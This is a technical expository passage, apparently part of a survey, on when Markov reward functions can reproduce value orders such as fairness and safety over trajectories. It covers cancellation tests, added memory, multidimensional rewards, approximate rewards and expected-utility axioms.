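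This method can produce far more components than necessary. Consider a ten-step version of the collision problem, in which one run is at least as safe as another if it is no worse at any step. Ten components are enough, one for each step. But the 252 runs with exactly five collisions are all incomparable with one another, so each must go in a separate chain, and the method produces 252 components. Its running time is polynomial in the number of trajectories, which doubles with every step.

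The hardness result applies when only the order is available. People who call one run safer than another can often explain which aspects they compared, such as crashes and scrapes, and those aspects can be used directly as the components. They are also easier to interpret than components produced by the chain method, each of which is just one way of completing the ranking and need not correspond to anything anyone cares about.

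### Incomparability within a value and conflict between values

A compatible utility and a grounding function are both vectors, but their entries mean different things. Suppose the robot has the labels "safety" and "speed", and its designer measures safety by crashes and scrapes. For each run, the program may then store minus the number of crashes, minus the number of scrapes and minus the number of minutes, of which only the first two belong to the meaning of "safety".

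If one run has fewer crashes than another and takes longer, it is safer but slower, so safety and speed conflict. An agent's value system is meant to settle such conflicts by setting how much each value counts. If one run has fewer crashes but more scrapes, however, neither is safer under the definition of safety. Putting weights on crashes and scrapes would set how many scrapes equal one crash, and so replace that definition with a different one. A program that treats the crash count, scrape count and time alike would do this without anyone noticing.

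A grounding function and a compatible utility also differ in what determines their number of entries. A grounding function has one entry for each label, because Definition 3.1 requires a complete order for each value. A compatible utility has at least as many entries as the order dimension, however many values there are. If someone reports only which runs they prefer overall, and representing their answers takes two numbers, those numbers could stand for safety and speed or for two aspects of safety. The answers alone are not enough to tell which. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking for a separate comparison for each value.

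### Earlier ways of scoring behaviour

Researchers had scored behaviour by values before either 2026 paper. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) looked for the sets of norms that best promote a value. They started from a consequentialist view, in which the worth of conduct depends on its results. In this line of work, a semantics function defines a value by scoring outcomes, and a norm scores well if the final outcomes it permits score well. A semantics function is an alignment function that scores only the end of a trajectory.

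This makes scoring easier but loses some distinctions. If the final state records only how many tasks each person has done, ABAB and AABB end in the same state and get the same fairness score. Someone who thinks taking turns is fairer than having A do the first two tasks cannot express this without adding more of the history to the state. Semantics functions also depend on more than the ranking of outcomes. To measure a norm's contribution, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much the score changes when the norm is added to different sets of other norms. Two semantics functions that rank outcomes identically could therefore give the same norm different Shapley values.

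Osman and d'Inverno organise meanings in value taxonomies, which are hierarchies with a broad concept such as fairness at the top, narrower concepts below it and checkable properties at the bottom. The framework combines scores from these properties according to the structure of the hierarchy. This again gives each piece of behaviour a number, and so produces a weak order. Unlike a bare alignment function, a taxonomy shows why one course of behaviour scores higher than another. But nobody ranks the behaviour directly, so the ranking depends on how the designers scale and combine the properties. Definition 3.2 specifies the ranking directly but includes no reasons for it.

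Designers who write an ethical reward directly skip both the order and the alignment function. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite work by Rodríguez-Soto and co-authors, in which reward functions express both the agent's values and the norms it must respect while pursuing its own goals. The return from any such reward still ranks trajectories, but the designer may never look at that ranking. Suppose A has had too little of the burdensome work in the past, and a designer adds a fairness reward of 1 whenever A gets the task. Over two steps, this ranks AA first, which may be what the designer wanted. Over a hundred steps, it still ranks giving A every task as fairest, even though A will have caught up long before the end.

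## When a reward function can reproduce the order

An alignment function gives one number to a whole trajectory, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at every step. In their companion article, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues connect the two through an assumption they label A1. It states that a trajectory's alignment with a value v is the sum of a reward over its state-action pairs:

𝒜ᵥ(τ) = Rᵥ(s₀, a₀) + Rᵥ(s₁, a₁) + … + Rᵥ(sₙ, aₙ)

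This suits their route example, since the time and fuel a drive takes are sums over its road segments. But they also give fairness as an example of a value label, with equal distribution of workload as one of its meanings. In the two-step task problem, a sum of rewards can express that meaning only if the state records something about the past. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make the same restriction in their order-first paper and call it a simplification.

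An order is additive if the return of some Markov reward function reproduces it exactly. Only one of the order's many alignment functions has to be a sum of rewards. In the collision problem, the scores −50 for cc, −1 for cn and nc, and 0 for nn are not such a sum, because cc would require a reward of −25 per collision and cn would require −1. The order is still additive, because the scores −2, −1 and 0 also represent it, and a reward of −1 per collision produces them. To show that an order is not additive, we therefore have to rule out all of its alignment functions.

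### The cancellation test

Without a discount, the return of a trajectory depends only on how often it uses each state-action pair. Each comparison in the order then becomes a linear condition on the unknown rewards:

- if τ′ is strictly better than τ, then G(τ′) − G(τ) > 0
- if τ and τ′ tie, then G(τ′) − G(τ) = 0

Ranking AB above AA requires R(A) + R(B) > 2R(A), so R(B) must be larger than R(A). Trajectories that contain the same steps in a different sequence get the same return. The 1,024 trajectories of the ten-step task problem therefore have at most 11 different returns, one for each number of tasks A can have, from 0 to 10.

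These conditions lead to a test that can show an order is not additive. The test uses pairs of trajectories, possibly repeated, in which one trajectory is at least as good as the other. In at least one pair, it must be strictly better. The better trajectory of each pair goes in one pile and the other goes in a second pile, with ties split either way. If both piles contain the same steps, each the same number of times, the order is not additive, because the pile of better trajectories would need a higher total return but identical steps give identical totals.

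If 𝒯 is finite, the converse also holds, so two such piles exist whenever no reward does. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. When a finite system like this one has no solution, we can multiply the conditions by suitable weights and add them to get the contradiction 0 > 0. Because the step counts are whole numbers, the weights can be too, and a weight of 3 means that a pair appears three times.

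### Two successes and two failures

| Reading | Order | Rewards that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness as equal workload | AB ~ BA ≻ AA ~ BB | none |
| Fairness as give and take, when A has received all the benefits | AA ≻ AB ~ BA ≻ BB | R(A) = 1, R(B) = 0 |
| Safety as few collisions | nn ≻ nc ~ cn ≻ cc | R(n) = 0, R(c) = −1 |
| Safety as no collision at all | nn ≻ nc ~ cn ~ cc | none |

Equal workload fails because it ranks AB above both AA and BB, but the return of AB is exactly halfway between theirs. The same problem arises with more tasks. Each task moved from B to A changes the return by the same amount, so the highest return comes from the least fair division, in which one person does everything, unless R(A) = R(B) and all divisions tie.

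"No collision at all" fails because of its ties. If nc and cc tie, then R(n) + R(c) = 2R(c), so R(n) = R(c), and nn ties with them too. In terms of the test, nn beats nc and cc ties with cn, yet both piles contain n twice and c twice.

A sum of rewards can reproduce the two orders that rank trajectories by a single count, either of A's tasks or of collisions. It cannot reproduce equal workload, which compares two counts, or "no collision at all", which depends only on whether a count is above zero. Of the 75 weak orders on the four trajectories of the task problem, only three are additive: the give-and-take order, its reverse, and the order in which everything ties.

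### Clocks and discounts

If rewards can depend on the time step, giving A the first task can earn a different reward from giving A the second. Such rewards can reproduce 17 of the 75 orders instead of three, including one in which only the first task matters. They still can't reproduce equal workload, because AB and BA together contain one task for A and one for B at each step, and so do AA and BB. The piles for "no collision at all" also match at each step, so these rewards can't reproduce that order either.

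Discounting is a special case of time-dependent rewards, in which a reward at the second step is γ times what it would be at the first, so it cannot reproduce either of the orders that failed without it. It also fails on the two that worked, since any γ below 1 gives AB and BA different returns, and likewise cn and nc, unless both actions earn the same reward. It can even reverse a strict comparison. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per collision, one collision at the first step gives a return of −1, while two collisions at the eighth and ninth steps give −0.48 − 0.43 = −0.91, so the run with two collisions counts as safer.

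In a footnote to the order-first paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues offer discounting as an option for anyone who wants to prioritise short-term alignment. This is reasonable as long as the designer realises that discounting changes the definition of "safety", which is easy to overlook because practitioners often choose the discount factor γ to help an algorithm converge.

### Which tasks have a reward

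Abel and colleagues studied when a reward function can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies, and a partial order over trajectories of fixed length. A reward function realises an order over policies if the policies' expected discounted returns from the starting state agree with that order. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict criterion requires all of them to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. A looser criterion lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

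Their main theorem is that every kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can realise. The proof uses two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The good trajectories use a different action in each state, and the bad ones use the same action in both. This has the structure of XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It is also the equal-workload order, with a second state in place of the second turn. Together, the two good trajectories use each of the four state-action pairs once, and so do the two bad ones. Changing the discount or the transition probabilities does not make the order realisable.

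A more natural example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. No Markov reward makes exactly these four policies optimal. Another example seems less worrying. Two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can give them different values. An order over trajectories avoids this problem because both policies produce the same behaviour.

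Abel and colleagues also show how to find a suitable reward whenever one exists. For trajectories, they use a linear program whose unknowns are the rewards and a margin ε. A trajectory ranked above another must have a return at least ε higher, and tied trajectories must have equal returns. The program makes ε as large as possible under these constraints. If the largest ε is positive, the corresponding rewards reproduce the order, and otherwise no reward does. For the collision count, with rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the solution is R(n) = 1 and R(c) = −1, with a margin of 2. For equal workload, the largest margin is 0, so no suitable reward exists.

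The same method works for policies, because a policy's value is also a linear function of the rewards. The coefficient of each state-action pair's reward is the expected discounted number of times the policy uses that pair. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any suboptimal policy can be improved into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, and any such sequence of changes that leads from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one passes through the fringe.

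All three algorithms run in time polynomial in the length of the task's description. A complete ranking of trajectories doubles in length with each extra step, so the method is fast only if the ranking has a short description or the designer supplies only some of the comparisons. The polynomial bound also requires that rewards can take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, for example, finding rewards that realise a given order over policies is NP-hard.

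A designer may want one reward for several environments. Combining the constraints from all of them finds such a reward if one exists, but there may be none even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the acceptable policies take a₁ in one state and a₂ in another. In one environment, a₁ leaves the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state, so these policies keep the agent in the first state. In the other environment the effects are swapped, so the agent stays in the second. A reward that depends only on the state cannot favour staying in the first state in one environment and in the second state in the other.

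If a reward function reproduces an order over all trajectories (sequences of states and actions), it does so in every environment with the same states and actions, because a trajectory's return does not depend on transition probabilities.

To estimate how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, and checked whether a reward function existed for each set. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95, and the standard set contained two policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function. Failures became more common as the sets grew and especially as the policies in them became less alike. Clearly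 more sets had a reward function under the looser criterion than under the strict one.

These results show that failures are not limited to contrived examples. They are weak evidence of how often no reward function can reproduce the order a value word describes, because people don't define "fairness" by picking policies at random. But the effect of dissimilar policies may matter for fairness, which often permits very different behaviours, such as AB and BA, while forbidding mixtures of them, such as AA.

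A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed this way. It used the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where each move had a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. Both acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent would move at right angles to the intended direction and rely on slipping to make progress. The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated this 50 times. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on behaviour that differed slightly from both. The comparison favours the designed reward because that reward already contained a lot of information about the right answer. It also shows that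 penalising the fire, which looks like an adequate definition of safety, can lead to less caution than the designer intended.

### Adding memory to the state

Both failed toy orders become additive if the state records a little of the past:

| Order | What the state records | Reward | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal workload | who had the last task: nobody, A or B | 1 if the task passes from one person to the other, otherwise 0 | AB and BA: 1; AA and BB: 0 |
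| No collision at all | whether a collision has occurred | −1 for the first collision, otherwise 0 | nn: 0; nc, cn and cc: −1 |

The cancellation argument no longer applies, because giving B a task after A has had one is now a different step from giving B the first task. The problems grow only slightly here. The task problem goes from one state to three and from two rewards to six, and the collision problem goes from one state to two.

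For safety, the same memory works for any number of steps if there is no discount, but for fairness it fails over longer sequences. Over four steps, the reward for passing the task on gives ABAB a return of 3 and AABB a return of 1, although both divide the work evenly. The state must record the difference between the number of tasks A has had and the number B has had. The agent then receives 1 when a task narrows the gap and −1 when it widens the gap. These rewards add up to minus the final gap, so the most even division has the highest return. With ten steps, the difference can take 19 values before the last task.

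If the state records the entire history, every weak order on a finite set of trajectories becomes additive, since the reward at each step can be the change in the alignment score. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction before giving axioms under which the reward need not depend on the history. Recording the history over ten steps would require 1,023 states instead of 19. Whether an order is additive thus depends on the state description as well as on the order, and a designer who finds that no reward reproduces the order can change either one.

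The agent must also be able to observe whatever the state records. In the two-step problem, an agent that knows who had the first task can always divide the work evenly, but one that does not know can do no better than toss a coin each time, which divides it evenly only half the time. If the rota is missing an entry or a sensor fails to detect a light collision, both the reward and the agent's choices will be wrong. In the companion article, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use neural networks that compute the reward from selected features of each state-action pair, so a tally helps only if it is one of those features.

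### Fairness along the way

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) argues that fairness in sequential decisions is often "inherently non-Markovian", meaning that it depends on the history and not just the current step. Its example is distributing 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 to each country every month. Each country gets 40,000 under either plan, but the second seems fairer because early access to a vaccine prevents more harm.

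They therefore distinguish several notions of fairness by when it is assessed. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness at every step. Bounded fairness is assessed at moments defined by some event, such as the delivery of each million doses. For each notion, a status function gives each person or country a number for how well it has done so far, such as its doses to date. Another function combines these numbers into a single score for the history. These scores give a weak order over trajectories, so all of these notions fit Definition 3.1.

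Long-term fairness and anytime fairness can rank the same behaviours differently. Suppose the task problem has four steps and we measure unfairness by the gap between A's and B's tallies. AABB and ABAB both end with a gap of 0, so they are equally fair in the long term. But the gaps after each step are 1, 2, 1 and 0 for AABB, and 1, 0, 1 and 0 for ABAB. If anytime fairness is minus the sum of the gaps, AABB scores −4 and ABAB scores −2, so taking turns is fairer by this measure. With the tallies in the state, a reward function can reproduce either order. The reward is the reduction in the gap for long-term fairness, and minus the new gap for anytime fairness.

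A Markov reward can sometimes reproduce an order that depends on history. The number of collisions, for example, depends on the whole history, but a reward function can penalise each collision when it occurs, without memory of earlier ones.

Alamdari and colleagues use memory to turn such problems into ordinary Markov ones. Their algorithm, FairQCM, learns from made-up experiences as well as real ones. They report that it needs less data than methods that learn from the entire history or rely on a neural memory.

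Storing past benefits in the state takes more memory as the number of people and steps grows. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, consider a state that stores the total benefit each person has received. If each step adds at most 1 to a person's total and the program rounds totals to the nearest unit, 100 steps require about 100 values per person, or about a million combinations for three people. They propose multiplying each person's total by a factor γₚ below 1 before adding the latest benefit, so that no total can exceed 1/(1 − γₚ). With γₚ = 0.9 the limit is 10, which leaves about a thousand combinations however long the problem lasts. In their experiments, an agent learned fair policies with discounted totals but increasingly failed with undiscounted ones as the problem got longer.

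The task problem is easier than the million combinations suggest, because exactly one person gets each task. After 100 tasks, three people's task counts have only 5,151 possible combinations. With two people, the state only has to record the difference between their counts, and each step adds two possible values.

Fading the totals also changes what "fairness" means. Suppose A does the first ten of twenty tasks and B does the other ten. The complete tallies are equal, but with γₚ = 0.9 the faded ones are 2.3 for A and 6.5 for B, so the arrangement counts as unfair to B. Kumar and Yeoh defend this by citing research that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. They also give the example of Alice, who collects benefits alone for ten steps before Bob joins. A complete tally then favours Bob until he catches up, although he was not deprived of anything before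 he joined. Starting the tally when Bob arrives would also solve this, without fading what happens afterwards. Whether old burdens should count for less is a question about what fairness means, and the size of a state space is not a good reason to decide it either way.

### Several rewards with lower bounds

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to use several rewards without adding them together. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each state-action pair a vector of rewards and counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return meets a lower bound in every component.

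This method can express equal workload without memory when applied to trajectories. Let each task for A earn (1, −1) and each task for B earn (0, 0), and set the lower bounds to 1 and −1. The first bound then requires A to have at least one task, and the second allows at most one. AB and BA each have a return of (1, −1) and meet both bounds. AA has (2, −2) and misses the second bound, while BB has (0, 0) and misses the first. Miura solves the XOR problem similarly, with bounds that keep the discounted use of a₂ between 2 and 8.

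Miura also proves when such vectors exist, by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A vector of rewards can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no unacceptable point is a weighted average of acceptable points. A single reward with one lower bound can do so exactly when no weighted average of acceptable points is also a weighted average of unacceptable points. If all the policies are deterministic, a vector exists unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one share a point. The vector may need as many components as there are unacceptable policies.

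Of the two toy orders that failed earlier, only "no collision at all" can be expressed with one reward and a bound. Under equal workload, A has 1 task in the acceptable trajectories and 0 or 2 in the others. Since 0 and 2 average to 1, one reward is not enough. Under "no collision at all", the acceptable trajectory has 0 collisions and the others have 1 or 2, whose averages never reach 0, so a reward of −1 per collision with a lower bound of 0 works. This order failed earlier only because the runs with collisions are tied and so needed equal returns. With a bound, their returns can differ as long as they are all below 0.

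Like any list of acceptable behaviour, bounds can express only orders with two levels, and Miura leaves general preferences over policies and trajectories for future work. The method also requires keeping the components separate, because a weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward and so cannot express equal workload. For example, with equal weights, the vector (1, −1) adds up to zero and the distinction is lost.

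### The nearest additive reward

If the state description is fixed and no reward reproduces the order, a designer can look for the one that comes closest. Drago and colleagues do this with a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. For a single weak order, the program chooses a utility u(τ) for every trajectory and a reward for every combination of time step, state and action. It minimises

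η = Σ (u(τ) − G(τ))²

where the sum runs over all trajectories. The best trajectory has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and neighbouring levels of the order must be at least ε apart. Tied trajectories share the same utility. For a partial order, the program does this for m complete rankings at once, one for each component of a compatible utility.

If the smallest possible η, written η*, is 0, the reward reproduces the order exactly. Conversely, an additive order gives η* = 0 if ε is small enough. The program can choose the utilities, which helps it reduce the error. For the collision count, it can give cn and nc the utility ½, which a reward matches exactly. If an engineer had fixed the utilities at −50, −1 and 0, rescaled to 0, 0.98 and 1, the smallest error would have been 0.23.

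The paper's closed-form solution needs a small correction. It inverts a matrix on the assumption that different rewards always produce different returns, which is false when there are two or more steps. Adding 1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second leaves every return unchanged, so the matrix has no inverse. Using a pseudo-inverse, which picks one of the equally good solutions, fixes this without changing η*.

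The toy problems are small enough to solve by hand. The table includes the fairness order based on Adams's theory when A is twice as capable as B, with ε = 0.01.

| Order | η* | Returns under the nearest reward | Trajectory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision at all | 0.25 | nn: 0.75; nc and cn: 0.25; cc: −0.25 | nn |
| Equal workload | 1 | 0.5 for all four | none |
| Adams, AB ~ BA ≻ AA ≻ BB | 0.255 | AA: 1.24; AB and BA: 0.75; BB: 0.25 | AA |

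For "no collision at all", the nearest reward produces the collision-counting order. It separates one collision from two, which the original did not, but it still favours the right behaviour. For equal workload, the nearest reward treats all four trajectories alike, so it gives the agent no guidance. For the Adams order, the nearest reward favours giving both tasks to A, which the order ranks below an even split. The errors in the first and last rows are almost the same size, but only the first row's reward leads to the right behaviour.

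Drago and colleagues prove that the loss from using the approximate reward is at most 2√(mη*), where η* is a squared error and m is the number of components. To measure the loss, they take a policy that is optimal for the original utility, find the closest policy that is optimal for the reward, and record how much utility is lost. They then repeat the comparison with the roles reversed and take the worst case. With several components, a policy is optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every component and better on one.

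For all three orders in the table, the bound is at least 1, which is the entire range of the utilities, so it guarantees nothing. It also tends to weaken as problems grow, because η* adds up the squared errors of all trajectories. If the reward is off by 0.05 on each of the 1,024 trajectories of a ten-step problem, η* is 2.56 and the bound is 3.2. The proof contains a more useful result for a single order, which is that any policy optimal for the reward loses at most twice the largest error on any one trajectory, or 0.1 in this example.

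This version also covers optimal policies other than the closest one, which the measure of loss leaves out. For equal workload, a reward that treats all trajectories alike makes every policy optimal. The closest optimal policy divides the work evenly, so the measured loss is 0. But an agent could just as well learn to give A all the work, and it would then lose 1, which is exactly twice the largest error.

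The loss may be small even when the mistake is serious, because the loss depends on utilities that the program sets to make the order easier to approximate. In the Adams example, the program gives AA a utility of 0.99 and an even split a utility of 1. An agent that gives both tasks to A then loses only 0.01 of utility, although nobody judged that arrangement to be almost perfectly fair. If people can say how large the gaps should be, the designer should fix the utilities before running the program. Otherwise, it is safer to check which comparisons the reward gets wrong and look for the missing memory. In the two-step task problem, recording who had the last task reduces η* to 0 for both fairness orders in the table.

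## From ranking trajectories to choosing policies under uncertainty

Even if a reward function reproduces an order exactly, the order may not determine which policy an agent should follow. An agent that fully controls its trajectory can choose the highest-ranked one. But if the environment or the policy involves chance, the agent can only choose a probability distribution over trajectories, which decision theorists call a lottery. A ranking of trajectories leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked.

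*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses three outcomes to explain the problem, where x is better than y and y is better than z. This ranking doesn't determine whether y is better than an even chance of x or z. In the collision problem, for example, counting collisions ranks none, one and two, but it doesn't determine whether one certain collision is safer than an even chance of none or two, which also averages one collision.

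### One order, two choices

Drago and colleagues give a numerical example with three trajectories, which we can read as runs with no collision, one collision and two collisions. It compares two policies, π and π′, using two alignment functions:

| | No collision | One collision | Two collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability under π′ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| First alignment function | 4 | 2 | 0 |
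| Second alignment function | 4 | 2 | −2 |

π has an expected score of 3 under both functions, while π′ has 3.2 under the first and 2.8 under the second. So π′ is better under the first function and π is better under the second. Both functions rank the three runs the same way, so an engineer who has only that ranking cannot tell which policy is safer.

Which policy is better depends on how a trajectory with one collision scores relative to those with none and two. Suppose a trajectory scores 1 with no collisions, x with one and 0 with two. Then π has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.5x and π′ has 0.8, so π is better exactly when x is above 0.6. The first function sets x at 0.5 and the second at about 0.67.

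Requiring the order to be additive sometimes determines which policy the agent chooses. In the collision problem without a discount, the return for one collision is always halfway between the returns for zero and two collisions, so x is 0.5 and the agent chooses π′. An owner who thinks the second collision is twice as bad as the first would want π, but no additive reward that reproduces the order makes the agent choose it.

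In other problems, the ranking of trajectories doesn't determine which policy to choose, even if rewards must be additive. Suppose a run has two steps, and each step has a reward of 0 if nothing goes wrong, −1 for a scrape or −k for a crash. Every k above 2 ranks the possible runs in the same order. But k still matters when the agent must choose between a certain scrape and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. If k = 3, the agent risks the crash, because its expected loss is 0.3 rather than 1. It accepts the scrape if k = 30, because the expected loss from risking a crash is then 3.

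### Policies that are better under every alignment function

Drago and colleagues therefore define dominance so that it does not depend on the choice of numbers. Policy π weakly dominates π′ if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function compatible with the order, and strictly dominates it if its expected utility is higher under every such function.

There are infinitely many compatible utilities, but their Theorem 5.1 gives a quick test for a complete order. We group tied trajectories into levels, rank the levels from best to worst, and let C(n) be the probability that a policy produces a trajectory in the best n levels. Then π weakly dominates π′ if and only if C(n) is at least as large for π as for π′ at every n. Strict dominance also requires C(n) to be larger for π at some n.

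The test works because we can write the difference in expected utility as

J(π) − J(π′) = Σ (uₙ − uₙ₊₁) × (C(n) for π − C(n) for π′)

where uₙ is the utility of level n and the sum runs over all levels except the last. The order requires each gap uₙ − uₙ₊₁ to be positive but doesn't limit its size. If no difference in C(n) is negative, the total cannot be negative either. If one of them is negative, making the corresponding gap large enough makes the total negative too.

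This is first-order stochastic dominance, a standard relation in economics and statistics. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) used it earlier to compare how often policies receive rewards of different ranks, and found that it generally leaves too many policies unranked.

A second example from Drago and colleagues illustrates this with four trajectories, from best to worst:

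| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability under π′ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C(n) for π | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C(n) for π′ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

Policy π is more likely than π′ to produce one of the best two trajectories, but also more likely to produce the worst, so neither policy dominates the other. If the four trajectories have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, π has the higher expected utility (2.9 versus 2.7). If the utilities are 10, 9, 8 and 1, π′ has the higher expected utility (8.1 versus 7.7).

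Such cases become more common as the number of levels grows. If we draw two distributions over k levels uniformly at random, one dominates the other with probability 2/k, which is 50 per cent for four levels and 18 per cent for the 11 levels of the ten-step collision count. Real policies are not random draws, so these figures are only a rough guide.

When a preference order has only two levels, dominance ranks every pair of policies. Equal workload in the two-step task problem has two levels, so a policy is better if it is more likely to divide the work evenly. Similarly, "no collision at all" ranks policies by their probability of avoiding collisions. The gaps between levels matter only when there are at least three levels.

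Drago and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it. If the two policies in each example are the only ones available, both are optimal. If the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones that depend on the history, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some alignment function. Dominance thus rules out the policies that no choice of gaps could justify, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining policies to choose.

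For a partial order, Drago and colleagues require the test to hold for every complete ranking that respects it. There can be up to |𝒯|! such rankings, and they conjecture that checking dominance is computationally hard, but this seems too pessimistic. The best n trajectories of any such ranking form an "upper set", which contains every trajectory that the partial order ranks above one of its members, and every upper set arises in this way. So it is enough to check whether any upper set is more probable under π′ than under π. This is an instance of the maximum closure problem, which minimum-cut algorithms solve in time polynomial in the number of trajectories.

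### Comparing policies with a reference

Weng proposes a way to choose among undominated policies without asking anyone how much better one reward is than another. The method starts with an order over single-step rewards and adds a reference point, such as a particular reward level, an acceptable history or a policy already in use. The best policy is the one for which a reward drawn at random from its history is most likely to be at least as good as one drawn at random from the reference.

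The same idea works for the levels of a trajectory order. If the reference in the first example is a run with one collision, π does at least as well with probability 1 and π′ with probability 0.8, so π is better. If the reference is a run with no collisions, the probabilities are 0.5 for π and 0.8 for π′, so π′ is better.

Choosing the reference thus has the same effect as choosing the gaps, and Weng shows that the method is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with numerical rewards. Still, people may find it easier to name a standard than a number. A robot's owner could ask for it to match the current human driver's safety as often as possible, without saying how many scrapes are as bad as a crash. But that standard also needs a justification, because a different one could favour a different policy.

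It may seem simpler to compare two policies directly and choose the one that is more likely to do better. Weng shows that this rule can produce cycles. Suppose there are five levels and three policies:

- The first policy produces the second level 51 per cent of the time and the fifth level 49 per cent of the time.
- The second policy always produces the third level.
- The third policy produces the first level 49 per cent of the time and the fourth level 51 per cent of the time.

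The first policy beats the second 51 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third 51 per cent of the time. But the third beats the first about 74 per cent of the time, so the rule does not determine which is best.

### Axioms for expected utility

To justify maximising expected return, we need preferences over lotteries as well as trajectories. Bowling and colleagues therefore start with a relation over probability distributions over finite histories. They prefer one policy to another if, from some length onwards, it always produces the preferred distribution. They then apply the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. The first two, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions for a weak order, now applied to lotteries. In the other two, A, B and C are lotteries and A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B:

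- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

The main argument for independence is that the two mixtures differ only when C does not occur, so the choice should depend only on how A compares with B. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking to get something better.

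Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so the ratios between differences in utility are now meaningful. To find it, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0, then looking for the probability p of the best outcome at which a lottery between the two is as good as the middle outcome. The middle outcome's utility is p. If an owner considers one certain collision exactly as safe as a 70 per cent chance of none and a 30 per cent chance of two, then x is 0.7 and the owner should choose π in the first example.

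An alignment function generally does not have this property, even if it represents the order over trajectories perfectly. For c crashes and s scrapes, the score −c − s/(s + 1) reproduces the order of the owner for whom scrapes only break ties. But an agent that maximises the expected score would choose a 50 per cent chance of a crash (−0.5) over three certain scrapes (−0.75), although the owner would probably much prefer the scrapes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that maximising expected utility is justified only if the utility comes from preferences over lotteries.

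### An axiom about time

The four axioms give a utility to each whole history. To get a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It uses lotteries to compare differences in utility. History A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D if an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C.

Let t be a single step and t·A the lottery A with that step added at the beginning. The axiom requires the lottery

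t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B

to be exactly as good as

t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

This means that the difference between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can depend on the step. All five axioms hold if and only if there is a utility that satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, and whose expected value ranks the lotteries.

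The axiom constrains attitudes to risk as well as time. If γ is 1, t is a collision, A is a collision-free step and B is another collision, then the first lottery produces one collision for certain, while the second is a coin toss between two and none. If safety depends only on the number of collisions, the axiom makes these options equally safe, so x in the coin-toss question must be 0.5. A designer who adds up a penalty for each collision makes the same assumption, probably without having considered it.

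Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a weaker condition called memorylessness, which requires the ranking of future lotteries to be the same whatever happened before. Together with the four standard axioms, it gives each step a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows:

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

To get ordinary sums of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1, they need a stronger axiom, additivity.

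A multiplier can express the view that a second collision is worse than the first. Let a collision have a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 2, and a clear step a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Runs with zero, one and two collisions then have utilities of 0, −1 and −3. Doubling these and adding 4 gives 4, 2 and −2, the values of the second alignment function from the first example. The agent now chooses π, and the state does not have to record earlier collisions. The axiom of Bowling and colleagues limits the multiplier γ(t) to at most 1, which rules out this solution.

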